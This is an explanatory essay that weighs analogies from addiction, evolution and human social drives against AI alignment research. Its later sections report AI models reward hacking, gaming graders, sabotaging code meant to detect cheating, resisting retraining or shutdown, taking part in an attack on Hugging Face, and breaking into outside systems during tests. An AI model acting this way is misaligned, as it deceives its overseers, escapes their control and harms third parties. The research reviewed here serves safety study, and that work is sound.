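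Obesity shows how quickly a reliable innate reward can become unreliable. The World Health Organization estimates that 890 million adults, about 16%, were obese in 2022, and that the rate had more than doubled since 1990. Genes can't have changed much in that time. Someone who studied appetite among farmers in 1900 would have thought it a very dependable guide to how much to eat. The failure is mild in one sense, because it harms mainly the eater and takes years to do so, but this is partly because a person can eat only so much. One of the essay's critics noted that an angry kitten won't kill anyone but an angry adult tiger might. Weakness limits the harm a failure can do, so an AI that can act on a mistaken goal without such a limit may not fail as mildly.

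Estimates of how often people become addicted to a drug depend on whether they count everyone or only those who have tried it. About 400 million people, or 7% of everyone over 15, have an alcohol use disorder. In an American survey that Anthony, Warner and Kessler analysed in 1994, 32% of tobacco users had become dependent at some point, as had 23% of heroin users, 17% of cocaine users and 15% of alcohol users. These figures are better evidence about the reward system than the rate in the whole population, because they leave out people who never tried the drug. *Reward button alignment* predicts that an AI with a brain-like design would get hooked on a button that gave it reward, much as people get hooked on drugs. The AI would first need a few "hits", because knowing about the button would not be enough. If the same is true of people and drugs, the low rate of heroin addiction partly reflects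 how few people have tried heroin.

In 1954, Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to switch on a brief current. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press either a lever for food or a lever for brain stimulation, and some rats chose the stimulation and starved.

In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose brain electrode, implanted for chronic pain, also gave her pleasure. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. Several times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. She is only one patient, and her pleas suggest that she still cared about something other than the stimulation. But her case complicates the argument from the pleasure button, because the people who say they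 would refuse to press it have never tried it.

### Counting the zeros

A long run without failures does put a limit on how often something fails. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

Showing from trials alone that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 trials (a rate of 10⁻⁵) takes 300,000 independent trials without a failure, because any higher rate would probably have produced at least one by then. Showing that the rate is below one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) takes three quadrillion. About 117 billion people have ever been born, so if each person counts as one trial and killing someone counts as a failure, this would require some 26,000 times as many people, none of whom had killed anyone.

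People aren't independent trials either, because everyone has a version of the same reward system, which selection had already tested for a very long time. By the formula from survey statistics used earlier, eight billion people with a correlation of 0.1 (a made-up figure) count as ten independent cases, and ten successes in a row would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 26%. The correlation doesn't weaken a prediction that the next baby will grow up to love its children, but it does weaken predictions about a different reward system. Similarly, thousands of aircraft of one model flying safely for years are strong evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about the first flight of a different one.

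The more basic problem is that people do kill. At 5.8 homicides per 100,000 people a year, about 0.4% of people, or one in 250, would kill someone over a 70-year life. This assumes that each homicide has one killer who kills only once, and it leaves out wars. The smallest reduction in Noosphere89's range would require a rate about 400 times lower, even if everyone would otherwise kill someone. In Japan, which has one of the lowest homicide rates in the world at around 0.2 per 100,000, the same calculation gives roughly one person in 7,000, which is still 14 times too many.

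A defender could answer that an AI should do better than a person because developers have better tools than a genome. Perhaps it will, but the human record supplies between two and four of the zeros, so most of them would have to come from the tools.

### How much the genes supply

The strong version also depends on how much must be built into a learner. A prior is what a learner leans towards before it sees any evidence. Noosphere89 argued that human priors about values must be weak, because genes can't point to concepts that a brain has yet to learn. If weak priors are enough for people, developers can rely mostly on training to instill values. David Xu disputed this in an online exchange. He thought that the genome encodes fairly strong priors and that good training data doesn't by itself determine what a learner wants. He appealed to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any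 level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Noosphere89 replied that the thesis covers every possible mind, and that even a weak prior would rule out most of the bad ones.

A prior can contain little information and still have a large effect. Byrnes has guessed that a reasonably complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode. That is tiny compared with a brain, but even a hundred yes-or-no settings allow about 10³⁰ combinations. How hard it is to find a good one depends on how many would work.

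Turner thinks many different settings of the inborn rewards would produce people with compatible values. He imagines someone growing up with the inborn rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He expects this person and the original to get along and to agree, say, on one part of the galaxy for bunnies and another for spiders. That is plausible for spiders. But if psychopathy comes from a difference in inborn drives, changing some other settings does much more harm, because it produces a person who feels no remorse.

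In 2005, Viding and colleagues studied seven-year-old twins and estimated that genes explained about two-thirds of the difference in callousness between extremely callous children and others. They found no sign that growing up in the same family made twins more alike in this respect. This fits Byrnes's view that inborn drives explain much of what other people attribute to upbringing. He would say that a child with kind parents learns kindness from them partly because her brain makes their approval rewarding. A learner without that drive could take in the same lessons merely as information about what parents like. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces many disputes between optimists and pessimists to whether they assume future AI will have such a drive. An AI without it might well behave in ways people would find psychopathic.

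Upbringing and circumstances still strongly affect what people do. The homicide rate in the Americas is about 15 per 100,000, some 75 times Japan's, and nobody thinks inborn drives differ nearly that much. The human record is therefore the result of human drives combined with particular kinds of society. AI developers can supply much of the social part, because models learn from an enormous amount of text about how people live together, but developers can't assume they have supplied the drives.

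The human reward system also keeps training people throughout their lives. When Byrnes questioned the argument, Noosphere89 suggested that people cope with unfamiliar situations because their reward system is always running and reacts as soon as they meet something new. That is a reasonable explanation of why someone who moves to a strange city usually stays the same sort of person. It also implies that some of the reliability comes from lifelong correction, which a model with frozen weights would not receive.

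### People with unchecked power

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who needed others' cooperation and could have done little harm without facing consequences. Only a few people have ever been free of those limits.

In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus worries most about two dangers, malevolent personality traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, and fanatical ideologies. His examples of fanaticism include Germany under Hitler, the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao. Malevolent people may lack the usual concern for others, but a fanatic can love his family and friends. The empathy that Noosphere89 calls reliable is mainly for family and the "ingroup", and an ideology can define who is outside that group.

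There have been far too few absolute rulers to support a claim about reliability. Thirty harmless ones in a row would show only that the failure rate was probably below 10%, and the real record includes some of the worst crimes in history. But rulers aren't typical people. Most wanted power and fought for it, so they may make ordinary human values look worse than they are. The 12.9% rate of psychopathy in organizations, compared with 1.9% in the community, is consistent with this, but it comes from three studies of 668 people in all, including purchasing professionals and the staff of an advertising agency as well as managers.

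In the discussion of Turner and Pope's argument, one participant suggested that human values look stable mainly because humans can do so little to change themselves. Turner asked whether someone with pills that could give him any value, and who knew what each pill would do, would take one that made him want the opposite of what he wants now. Most people surely wouldn't. The participant then gave a different example, of an AI that runs a company and gets its reward from the share price on a ticker. While the AI is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker. Its reward function hasn't changed, but it now has an easier way to get the reward.

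This AI wants reward, though Turner would say most trained systems won't want it above everything else. His question about the pills also gives a good reason to think that an AI that cared about people would try to keep caring about them. But a person can protect his values like this only when he sees that a choice would change them. Hardly anyone decides to become an alcoholic, but someone may decide to have a drink a thousand times before he notices that drinking has become more important to him than things he used to care about.

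## Human social drives and whether AI training supplies them

Inborn drives may make most people fairly decent, but that is reassuring about AI only if trained systems will have something like those drives. Developers could work out what the drives are and write them into an AI's reward, or a model could imitate what people write and so pick up the behaviour the drives produce.

### Sympathy and approval

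Steven Byrnes has tried to identify the drives that matter. In two essays from 2025, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*, he traces much of human kindness, and a good deal of human vanity, to one circuit in the steering part of the brain. The circuit responds to how another person seems to feel. Its effect depends on whether the brain classes that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whom the person is thinking about. If Ana is watching Ben, her brain can produce four kinds of reward:

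| | Ben is thinking about something else | Ben is thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is a friend | Sympathy Reward: his happiness feels good to her and his suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good if he is pleased with her and bad if he isn't |
| Ben is an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: his suffering feels good to her | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with him feels good |

Byrnes thinks bodily arousal, which tracks how much an encounter matters, multiplies the effect. Ana's reward is roughly s × a × f, where s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a is her arousal, and f is how good or bad Ben seems to feel. If a is 3 when she meets her idol and 0.5 when she meets a stranger, a smile from the idol is six times as rewarding as the same smile from the stranger. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths have unusually low arousal, so they feel little sympathy and care little about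 approval. Arousal doesn't multiply most other drives, such as hunger, so those keep their normal strength in sociopaths.

People can feel sympathy for someone who isn't present, and Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how. If spiders were unpleasant only when visible, people would learn to deal with them by closing their eyes. He thinks Thought Assessors prevent this by making the thought of a nearby spider unpleasant too. In the same way, the thought of a friend in hospital can hurt even when she is in another city.

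Someone can escape this discomfort by helping the friend or by not thinking about her. People also persuade themselves that a sufferer is an enemy, hardly a person, or doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention. Part of his answer is the drive for approval, because people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate when others would admire that.

### From approval to pride

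Suppose Nadia starts work in a bakery at sixteen. She admires the head baker, who can't stand a dirty bench. Byrnes's theory would explain what happens next roughly like this:

1. The baker notices her clean bench and smiles at her. He matters to her, he is pleased, and he is looking at her, so the reward is strong.
2. Her reward system learns which thoughts go with such moments. Picturing his reaction now brings a fainter reward, even on his day off.
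3. Picturing it takes no effort, so she does it often. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did something like this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He identifies the feeling it brings with pride.
4. She cleans the bench when she is alone and gets annoyed with a colleague who doesn't.
5. When she thinks about herself, she partly sees herself as others would. Thoughts of herself as a tidy person therefore feel good, and she comes to regard tidiness as part of who she is. Her wish to leave early feels like a temptation.

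If everyone in the kitchen had admired speed and laughed at fussiness, Nadia might have come to see her urge to scrub as a bad habit. Her social drive makes her care about whatever the people she admires care about, which could be honesty or a style of jeans.

A reader of *Social drives 2* found a gap in its account of why people punish others. Someone can win approval by scolding a messy colleague only if people already take scolding as a sign that the scolder values cleanliness, and nobody could have learned to read scolding that way before anyone had scolded. Byrnes responded by adding an earlier stage, in which people get angry for ordinary reasons, such as wanting pizza when their sister wants sushi. Once everyone has noticed that people get angry about things they consider bad, people can use anger to show what they value. Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail how the brain would come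 to treat the sister as an enemy.

The neuroscience is speculative. Byrnes calls the circuit hypothetical and says that, as far as he knows, researchers have not identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He guesses they are among hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. His preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is subtitled "a sketch". He likes the simplicity of a single circuit but says there could just as well have been two, three or seven.

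Other researchers explain norm-following differently. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a dedicated psychological system for learning norms, obeying them and punishing those who break them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people genetically inherit machinery specialized for rules, and offers an explanation based on cultural evolution. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is closer to Byrnes's view, because it argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history. If people have a dedicated system for norms, an engineer who copied only the drive for approval would leave that system out. If norm-following comes mostly from culture, a model that learns from human writing might acquire more of it than Byrnes's theory suggests.

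### Finding drives that nobody has written down

Byrnes expects that specifying the drives behind compassion will take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, which nobody has written yet, but a programmer can already put anything else into an AI's reward. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* gives the example of an inborn drive to predict stock prices correctly, and argues that we should expect dangerous, non-human motives unless people work to prevent them.

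The reader who replied that simple drives should be discoverable by experiment has a good point. Nobody can change a child's drives and raise her again, but researchers could do this thousands of times with simulated creatures. Ackley and Littman's simulation found useful reward systems by trial and error. However, its creatures had to avoid predators, and a program can check whether a creature is alive more easily than whether it is kind.

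Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate drives, one produces real kindness and ten produce creatures that behave kindly only when someone is watching. If all eleven pass the researchers' tests, one picked at random has a 91% chance of being the wrong kind. Observing the creatures secretly would help if they were too simple to suspect it. The right drive might also have different effects outside the simulation, because in humans it works alongside a human body and a long childhood among other people. Experiments could narrow the search a great deal, but researchers would still need a theory of why the successful drive worked before relying on it in a much more capable system.

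Byrnes thinks that training models on people's ratings, as developers already do, has a different effect from a drive for approval. If someone presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule, he expects the robot to want to be noticed following rules, so it could still break them when nobody is watching. Nadia's reward in the empty bakery, by contrast, depends on her own thoughts, so a shabby plan can feel bad before she acts on it, even if nobody would ever find out.

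Byrnes calls rewards that ignore a learner's thoughts "behaviorist", and says nearly all reward functions in the AI literature are of this kind. Developers could instead score a model's written reasoning, or try to read its activations. But the model might then learn to have thoughts that get good scores while still acting on other motives. So giving an AI a reward labelled "approval" isn't enough unless the reward can respond to the right thoughts without teaching the AI to disguise them.

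### Why each side finds the other strange

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* argues that many disputes about AI come from unstated expectations about Approval Reward. Optimists are thinking of people and current language models, which often act as if they have it, while pessimists are thinking of goal-directed agents without it.

Byrnes thinks that whether an AI acquires human social drives depends on how developers build it. Language models imitate people, so they show some of the behaviour that approval produces in humans. He says he doesn't know whether that behaviour would last as they became more powerful, and he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence. An AI that gets its motives from reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it there, which they don't yet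 know how to do. Byrnes also doesn't think Approval Reward can fit into the framework of decision theory, where an idealized agent simply picks whatever best serves a fixed goal.

One of his six examples is how people feel about their goals changing. Consider an AI whose only goal is to cure cancer, and whose developers offer to retrain it to design batteries. It expects to save a million lives if it keeps its goal and none if it accepts the offer. Retraining would defeat its only goal, so it has a reason to resist even though nobody gave it a drive to protect its goals.

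Byrnes argues that people's wishes about their own wishes come mostly from wanting approval. Suppose a student wants to cure cancer at twenty and becomes a carpenter at thirty. She probably doesn't think she should have defended her earlier goal. She cares what sort of person her friends and idols would admire, and they may well admire someone who can change course. Wanting their approval doesn't push her to keep a goal merely because she has it.

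People do protect some of their values, though. Most would refuse Turner's pill, which would make them want the opposite of what they want now, and a group that prizes loyalty can make its members very stubborn about their values. Byrnes allows for this by saying approval is the main source of such wishes but not the only one. An AI with a similar drive might therefore accept correction from people it admired and resist it from others. Developers would have to make sure that it admired them and didn't come to prefer the opinion of, say, other AI systems.

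This diagnosis explains why the two sides so often find each other's examples bizarre, but not the whole disagreement. Belrose, for instance, is optimistic mainly because developers can change a network's weights directly. In a comment on his essay, Byrnes does not claim that Approval Reward would definitely solve the problem.

### Social drives in a powerful AI

In a later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what would happen if developers managed to copy these drives. He would leave out the two that concern enemies, although he worries that an AI with no capacity for spite might be worse at understanding people's feelings.

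Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. The desire for approval is supposed to prevent this, because people would hate the plan and an AI that cared about their opinion would be ashamed of it. But Byrnes is torn about whether this would work in an AI far more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted.

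On the pessimistic side, he notes that when he is tempted to lie, he often pictures getting caught. If the shame of exposure would be 1,000 times as bad as the lie is useful, lying is unattractive whenever the chance of exposure seems higher than one in 1,000. A much cleverer AI could think of lies with a one-in-a-million chance of exposure. And if it mainly wanted admiration, it could get more by altering people's brains than by deserving it.

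His optimistic argument is that some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they cannot brainwash into respecting them. Pride can therefore guide behaviour without any plan to obtain real praise. His pessimistic argument is that people who lose contact with others, or gain unchecked power over them, tend to start behaving in strange or harmful ways. People's sense of what others would approve of may need regular correction from real people who are able to object.

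Another question is whose feelings an AI would care about. People recognize one another partly through inborn cues such as faces and voices, but they still disagree about whether the feelings of flies and bees matter. An AI could ignore humans' feelings, or spend resources on making teddy bears happy. It might also recognize that humans disapproved and not care, just as most people don't care what birds think of their behavior.

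### How human an AI needs to be

A language model might acquire some human motives without anyone identifying the underlying drives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is expressing his own views, has asked how much safety depends on whether AI systems acquire such motives. He starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives, that the world such a system would like best would be worthless to humans, and that a superintelligence could create that world.

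Carlsmith is unsure whether AI motives will be alien, since language models already have concepts such as goodness that training can build on. But he thinks models could well turn out strange, and mentions one whose reasoning about whether to cheat on a task broke down into repeated, nonsensical fragments.

His main objection is that strangeness alone doesn't lead to disaster. An image classifier can mistake a gorilla for a school bus after someone alters the picture in a way that wouldn't fool a person, but it may still sort ordinary photographs well, including many unlike those in its training. Similarly, an AI with alien motives will behave oddly in some situations. This leads to catastrophe only if those situations actually arise and the odd behavior involves seizing power.

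Carlsmith thinks the alien-drives argument assumes that developers are, in effect, choosing a permanent ruler of the universe. Almost any flaw in such a ruler could be fatal, and few people would trust a human with the job either. He would rather have developers build AI systems that follow instructions safely and let people correct them, which a system could do while being quite unlike a person.

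Someone objected that a capable AI searches through its options, and that a hard search finds exactly the unusual plans on which its judgement and ours differ. Two people who agree about everyday life might disagree sharply about the best possible use of a galaxy. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously, but hopes an AI can treat seizing power as an honest person treats lying. Such a person rejects each lie as it comes up rather than searching for the plan that leads to the fewest lies in the world. If the AI's idea of honesty were slightly off, it would reject slightly different statements, which might do little harm. But he admits that an AI pursuing a distant goal could look for plans its rules had failed to rule out.

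Willingness to accept correction might also gradually disappear. An AI that accepts changes can accept a change that makes it reject later ones, and it may then refuse to change back. If each generation of AI had a 1% chance of losing this trait for good, only about 37% of lineages would still have it after 100 generations. Carlsmith answers that AI systems that still accepted correction could help developers keep the trait in the next generation. That seems reasonable if each step is small, but it is less reassuring if an AI becomes much more capable, or developers adopt a completely new design, before anyone has studied how the previous generation behaves.

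Carlsmith therefore doesn't think an AI must be human-like to be safe. He also considers whether language models will be more human-like than people expect, and doesn't regard this as simply good news. Developers copy, retrain and shut down models. A person would resent this, and a model that had learned to respond as people do might react similarly.

### Human drives as a danger

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* in 2026. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate what people have produced plausibly leads it to imitate human drives too, including self-preservation. They think training on human ratings makes this worse, because it rewards answers for their effect on the person who rates them.

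Bengio and colleagues propose an AI that predicts what agents will do without being an agent itself. An AI with a stake in being right might predict that a bank will fail because the prediction would start a run on the bank and so come true. They want to train the predictor so that the consequences of its published answers never feed back into its training, which would leave it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. If a task required planning or action, separate code that people could inspect would handle it, and the predictor would screen what that code did.

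The claim that models import human drives is a hypothesis. A model can predict what a frightened character would say without being afraid. Bengio and colleagues also cite the argument that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an AI trained on no human text might still resist being switched off. Researchers could try to distinguish the two causes by shutting an AI down after it had finished its only task. An imitated fear of death would still give it a reason to resist, but concern for the task would not. Changing the training text could help with imitated fear but would do little about resistance that comes from pursuing a goal.

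A related argument from evolutionary theory holds that an AI is more like a beaver's dam than a beaver, because people make it for their own purposes. Animals protect themselves because those that didn't left fewer descendants. Selection also shaped dam-building, but it did so because dams benefit beavers, and the dam itself has no drive to survive. One supporter of this argument imagines asking a model trained only on human text about the right not to be killed. The model would probably endorse the right for everyone, "especially in my own case", as most people would. In the supporter's view, a well-trained AI would endorse the right for humans without claiming it for itself.

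The argument gives a good reason to think that intelligence doesn't require self-interest. It doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing will lack self-interest, because the AI could learn it by imitation, which is not how beavers come to build dams. A critic added that other human motives are worrying too, besides self-preservation. Ambition, the wish to dominate and loyalty to one's own tribe are also common in people, and human writing is full of them. Imitation could pass these on along with kindness, whereas an engineer who understood the drives could try to include some and leave out others.

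Byrnes and LawZero both want an AI that tells the truth, but they would make it honest in opposite ways. Byrnes tentatively favours an AI with the temperament of a disagreeable nerd, who takes pride in finding out what is true and telling other people. LawZero's predictor would be honest because it would have no stake in what anyone believed. Byrnes's AI could go wrong if it came to admire something more than honesty. That risk doesn't apply to the predictor, but once people use it to control a system that acts in the world, their safety depends on whether it can recognize every harmful action that system might propose.

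## What trained AI systems have done, set against the predictions

Researchers can now check arguments from biology against the behaviour of trained systems. Since 2021 they have run experiments in which a system's learned goal could differ from the intended one, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' computers during tests. These results help to judge a biological comparison only if it is clear what people would have expected from it.

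### What each comparison predicts

The comparisons lead to different predictions about how often learned goals depart from intended ones, what the departures look like, whether they grow as systems become more capable, and whether more training corrects them. Few of the writers who reason from biology addressed all four questions, and hardly any gave numbers, so their arguments need to be made more specific before evidence could show them to be wrong.

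Someone who reasons from natural selection should expect nearly every AI system to depart from its training objective once it has options it lacked in training. They should expect the system to want things that were merely correlated with reward, as people want sugar, and not to adopt the training objective when it learns what that is. They should also expect misbehaviour to get worse as abilities grow, and corrections to hold only in situations like those where developers applied them.

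Breeding suggests smaller departures from what developers want. A system should come close to what its developers checked for and go wrong mainly in other respects. If they keep selecting for the behaviour they want while abilities rise gradually, misbehaviour won't necessarily increase. Muir's hens suggest that agents scored individually may harm each other, and the Brelands' raccoon suggests that old habits may return even while the trainer is rewarding new ones.

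Pope's comparison with human learning implies that an AI's values come from the experiences that training rewarded, and that a small change in rewards makes a small change in values. Belrose argued that gradient descent should remove unwanted tendencies easily. Turner expected that ordinary training would not produce systems that mainly want reward.

Noosphere89's claim about the innate reward system is the boldest. It implies that nearly every AI system should turn out decent, and that one that fails should do nothing worse than mess up a kitchen. In Byrnes's version, a system's behavior depends on how developers build it. A model that mostly imitates people should behave fairly well, but it should become more ruthless as reinforcement learning supplies more of its motives.

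Some common predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. "A powerful enough AI will want something strange" doesn't specify how powerful, so any well-behaved system can count as not yet powerful enough. "Developers will be surprised", the moral of Byrnes's story about Ev, doesn't specify what will surprise them. "Training will mostly work" is also too vague unless someone decides beforehand how much misbehaviour would prove it wrong.

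### Agents that ran past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and dodges monsters and obstacles to earn a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

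*CoinRun* (2023), a later study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.1% of altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it on its way through a level, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and his co-authors built other games with the same kind of ambiguity. They rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests,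 even though the extra keys were useless.

The keys resemble sugar and fat in human evolution, and Langosco and colleagues point out that people care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. But the comparison with human learning predicts the same result, since a man who grew up poor may keep saving every penny long after he has more than he can spend. The experiment therefore can't support one comparison over the other, and neither gives a reason to expect colour to matter more than shape.

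Agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent pursue them everywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese, though, agents kept relying on its usual location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. Each of these changes to training also required a researcher to think of moving the reward.

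### Bad code and bad character

Those agents had learned only their game. Before its later training begins, a language model has already learned about an enormous number of real and fictional people, and this seems to change what effects narrow training can have.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained chat models on several thousand examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. Some said that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the main set of questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

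The educational examples are the most informative because they also taught the model to write unsafe code but did not produce the same result. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* proposes that the model infers from its training data what role it should play, then plays that role elsewhere. An assistant who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious, whereas one who writes it for a class is probably a teacher.

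*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports tests of models trained on odd but harmless preferences, aesthetic in one dataset and scatological in another. The models answered eight of Betley's questions, and an AI judge classed 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after the aesthetic training and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after the scatological training. Another group had reported 4.0% after training on openly misaligned code. Some of the effect that researchers attribute to malicious data may therefore result from unusual training of any kind. GPT-4o's 20% is still much higher, although the comparison is rough because the models and judges differ.

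None of the biological comparisons led anyone to expect such broad shifts in personality. The shifts contradict the expectation that small changes in training make small changes in values. A nurse who learns to cut corners on paperwork, for example, doesn't usually come to support tyranny as a result. The floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes are a poor precedent, because their link to tameness is doubtful and would not have suggested a malicious character anyway. The most likely explanation is that pre-training, which no animal undergoes, has already taught the model to imitate many characters, so a little more training can change which one it plays.

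### Cheating that spread

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar spread from reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through training documents or in its instructions. They then ran reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit and signal success before the tests could check anything. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. In about 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating.

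The remedy was to change the instructions during training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of the wording. One version asks the model to cheat whenever it can, because this helps the developers find faults in their tasks. The harshest tells it that only dangerously misaligned AIs would ever cheat like this. Anthropic found that giving the model permission to cheat reduced the later misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, even though it still cheated nearly all the time.

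People also treat an act differently when the rules allow it. Someone can regularly bluff at poker without starting to lie at work. Natural selection has no equivalent of this permission, and animal training has only a partial one. A police dog can learn to bite a padded sleeve and leave children alone, but its handler can't change what biting means to the dog by explaining the reason for the exercise.

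The result has been hard to reproduce. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the instructions described the cheats, all four learned to cheat under most settings. But even in the most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the tests was only about 4 to 6%. Individual rates varied widely. One small model that had learned about the cheats from documents framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials but gave bad answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved significantly better after one version of the training.

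Permission to cheat didn't clearly help either. One reader of the study by Golechha and colleagues pointed out that the instruction to cheat produced the highest average misalignment, contrary to Anthropic's result, though with wide error bars. So cheating can spread to other misconduct, but how far seems to depend heavily on the model and the training.

In the same experiments, one model seemed to behave a little like the Brelands' raccoon. It learned to cheat and then lost the habit, although cheating was still rewarded. But some models that forgot how to cheat relearned it with further training, whereas the raccoon got worse as its training went on.

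### Whether models come to want the score

A model that cheats may have learned a trick, or it may have acquired the goal of scoring well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests this by changing what a model believes its grader prefers and measuring how far its behaviour shifts to match. OpenAI's o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over the course of reinforcement learning. In GPT-OSS-120B, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

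In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model attacked other organizations' systems to steal an answer key and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version they started from had never made an unauthorized attack. Yet the trained model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and they found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself or to collect reward beyond its current task.

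Turner's prediction was about ordinary training, and Anthropic deliberately chose faulty environments. But Anthropic considers them a plausible stand-in for those of a developer who puts too little effort into preventing cheating, which counts against the prediction. The model's good behaviour in other settings somewhat supports the prediction, because a system that wanted reward above everything would presumably look for it there too.

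*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes a commentator who compares such models to people with an addiction. Someone who gets violent when drunk can stay away from alcohol, but giving the model a difficult test is like locking it in a liquor store. The comparison fits a model that misbehaves only when it has a grader. But developers and customers decide where an AI works, while the person chooses to stay out of the store, so the comparison is less comforting than it sounds.

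Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them made contact with each other, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. Many believed their own task was impossible, and they were more interested in fooling the scorer than in finding legitimate solutions. They recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

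Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help others, the opposite of what a bullying hen does. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model. Hamilton's rule would favour great sacrifices between identical copies, since their relatedness, r, would be 1, but nobody has shown that training selected these agents for helping their copies. A researcher suggested a simpler cause, that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. They also relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts and found that it made mistakes, so their account of the agents' motives could change.

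Models that know about graders sometimes pursue the grade, whereas people who learn about genes don't start trying to make more copies of their own. One difference is that a model has read about graders before reinforcement learning begins, while our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to favour. When models pursued the grade, the learned goal was close to the training objective, and the problem was that the objective differed from what the developers intended.

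One of the investigators, who studies such risks for a living, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had not expected the attack. Someone who knew about Muir's hens might have worried about agents harming one another, but probably not about hundreds of them cooperating against an outside company.

### Written principles and real intrusions

Developers can also tell a model in words what they want. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it hopes they will have. In the original version of this method, from 2022, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices supplied the reward. A breeder can't explain to a fox how it should behave. A parent can explain a rule to a child, which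 is more like what developers do, although children often understand rules that they don't follow.

Claude models have also broken rules they seem to understand. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which the models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents, or tried to evade oversight.

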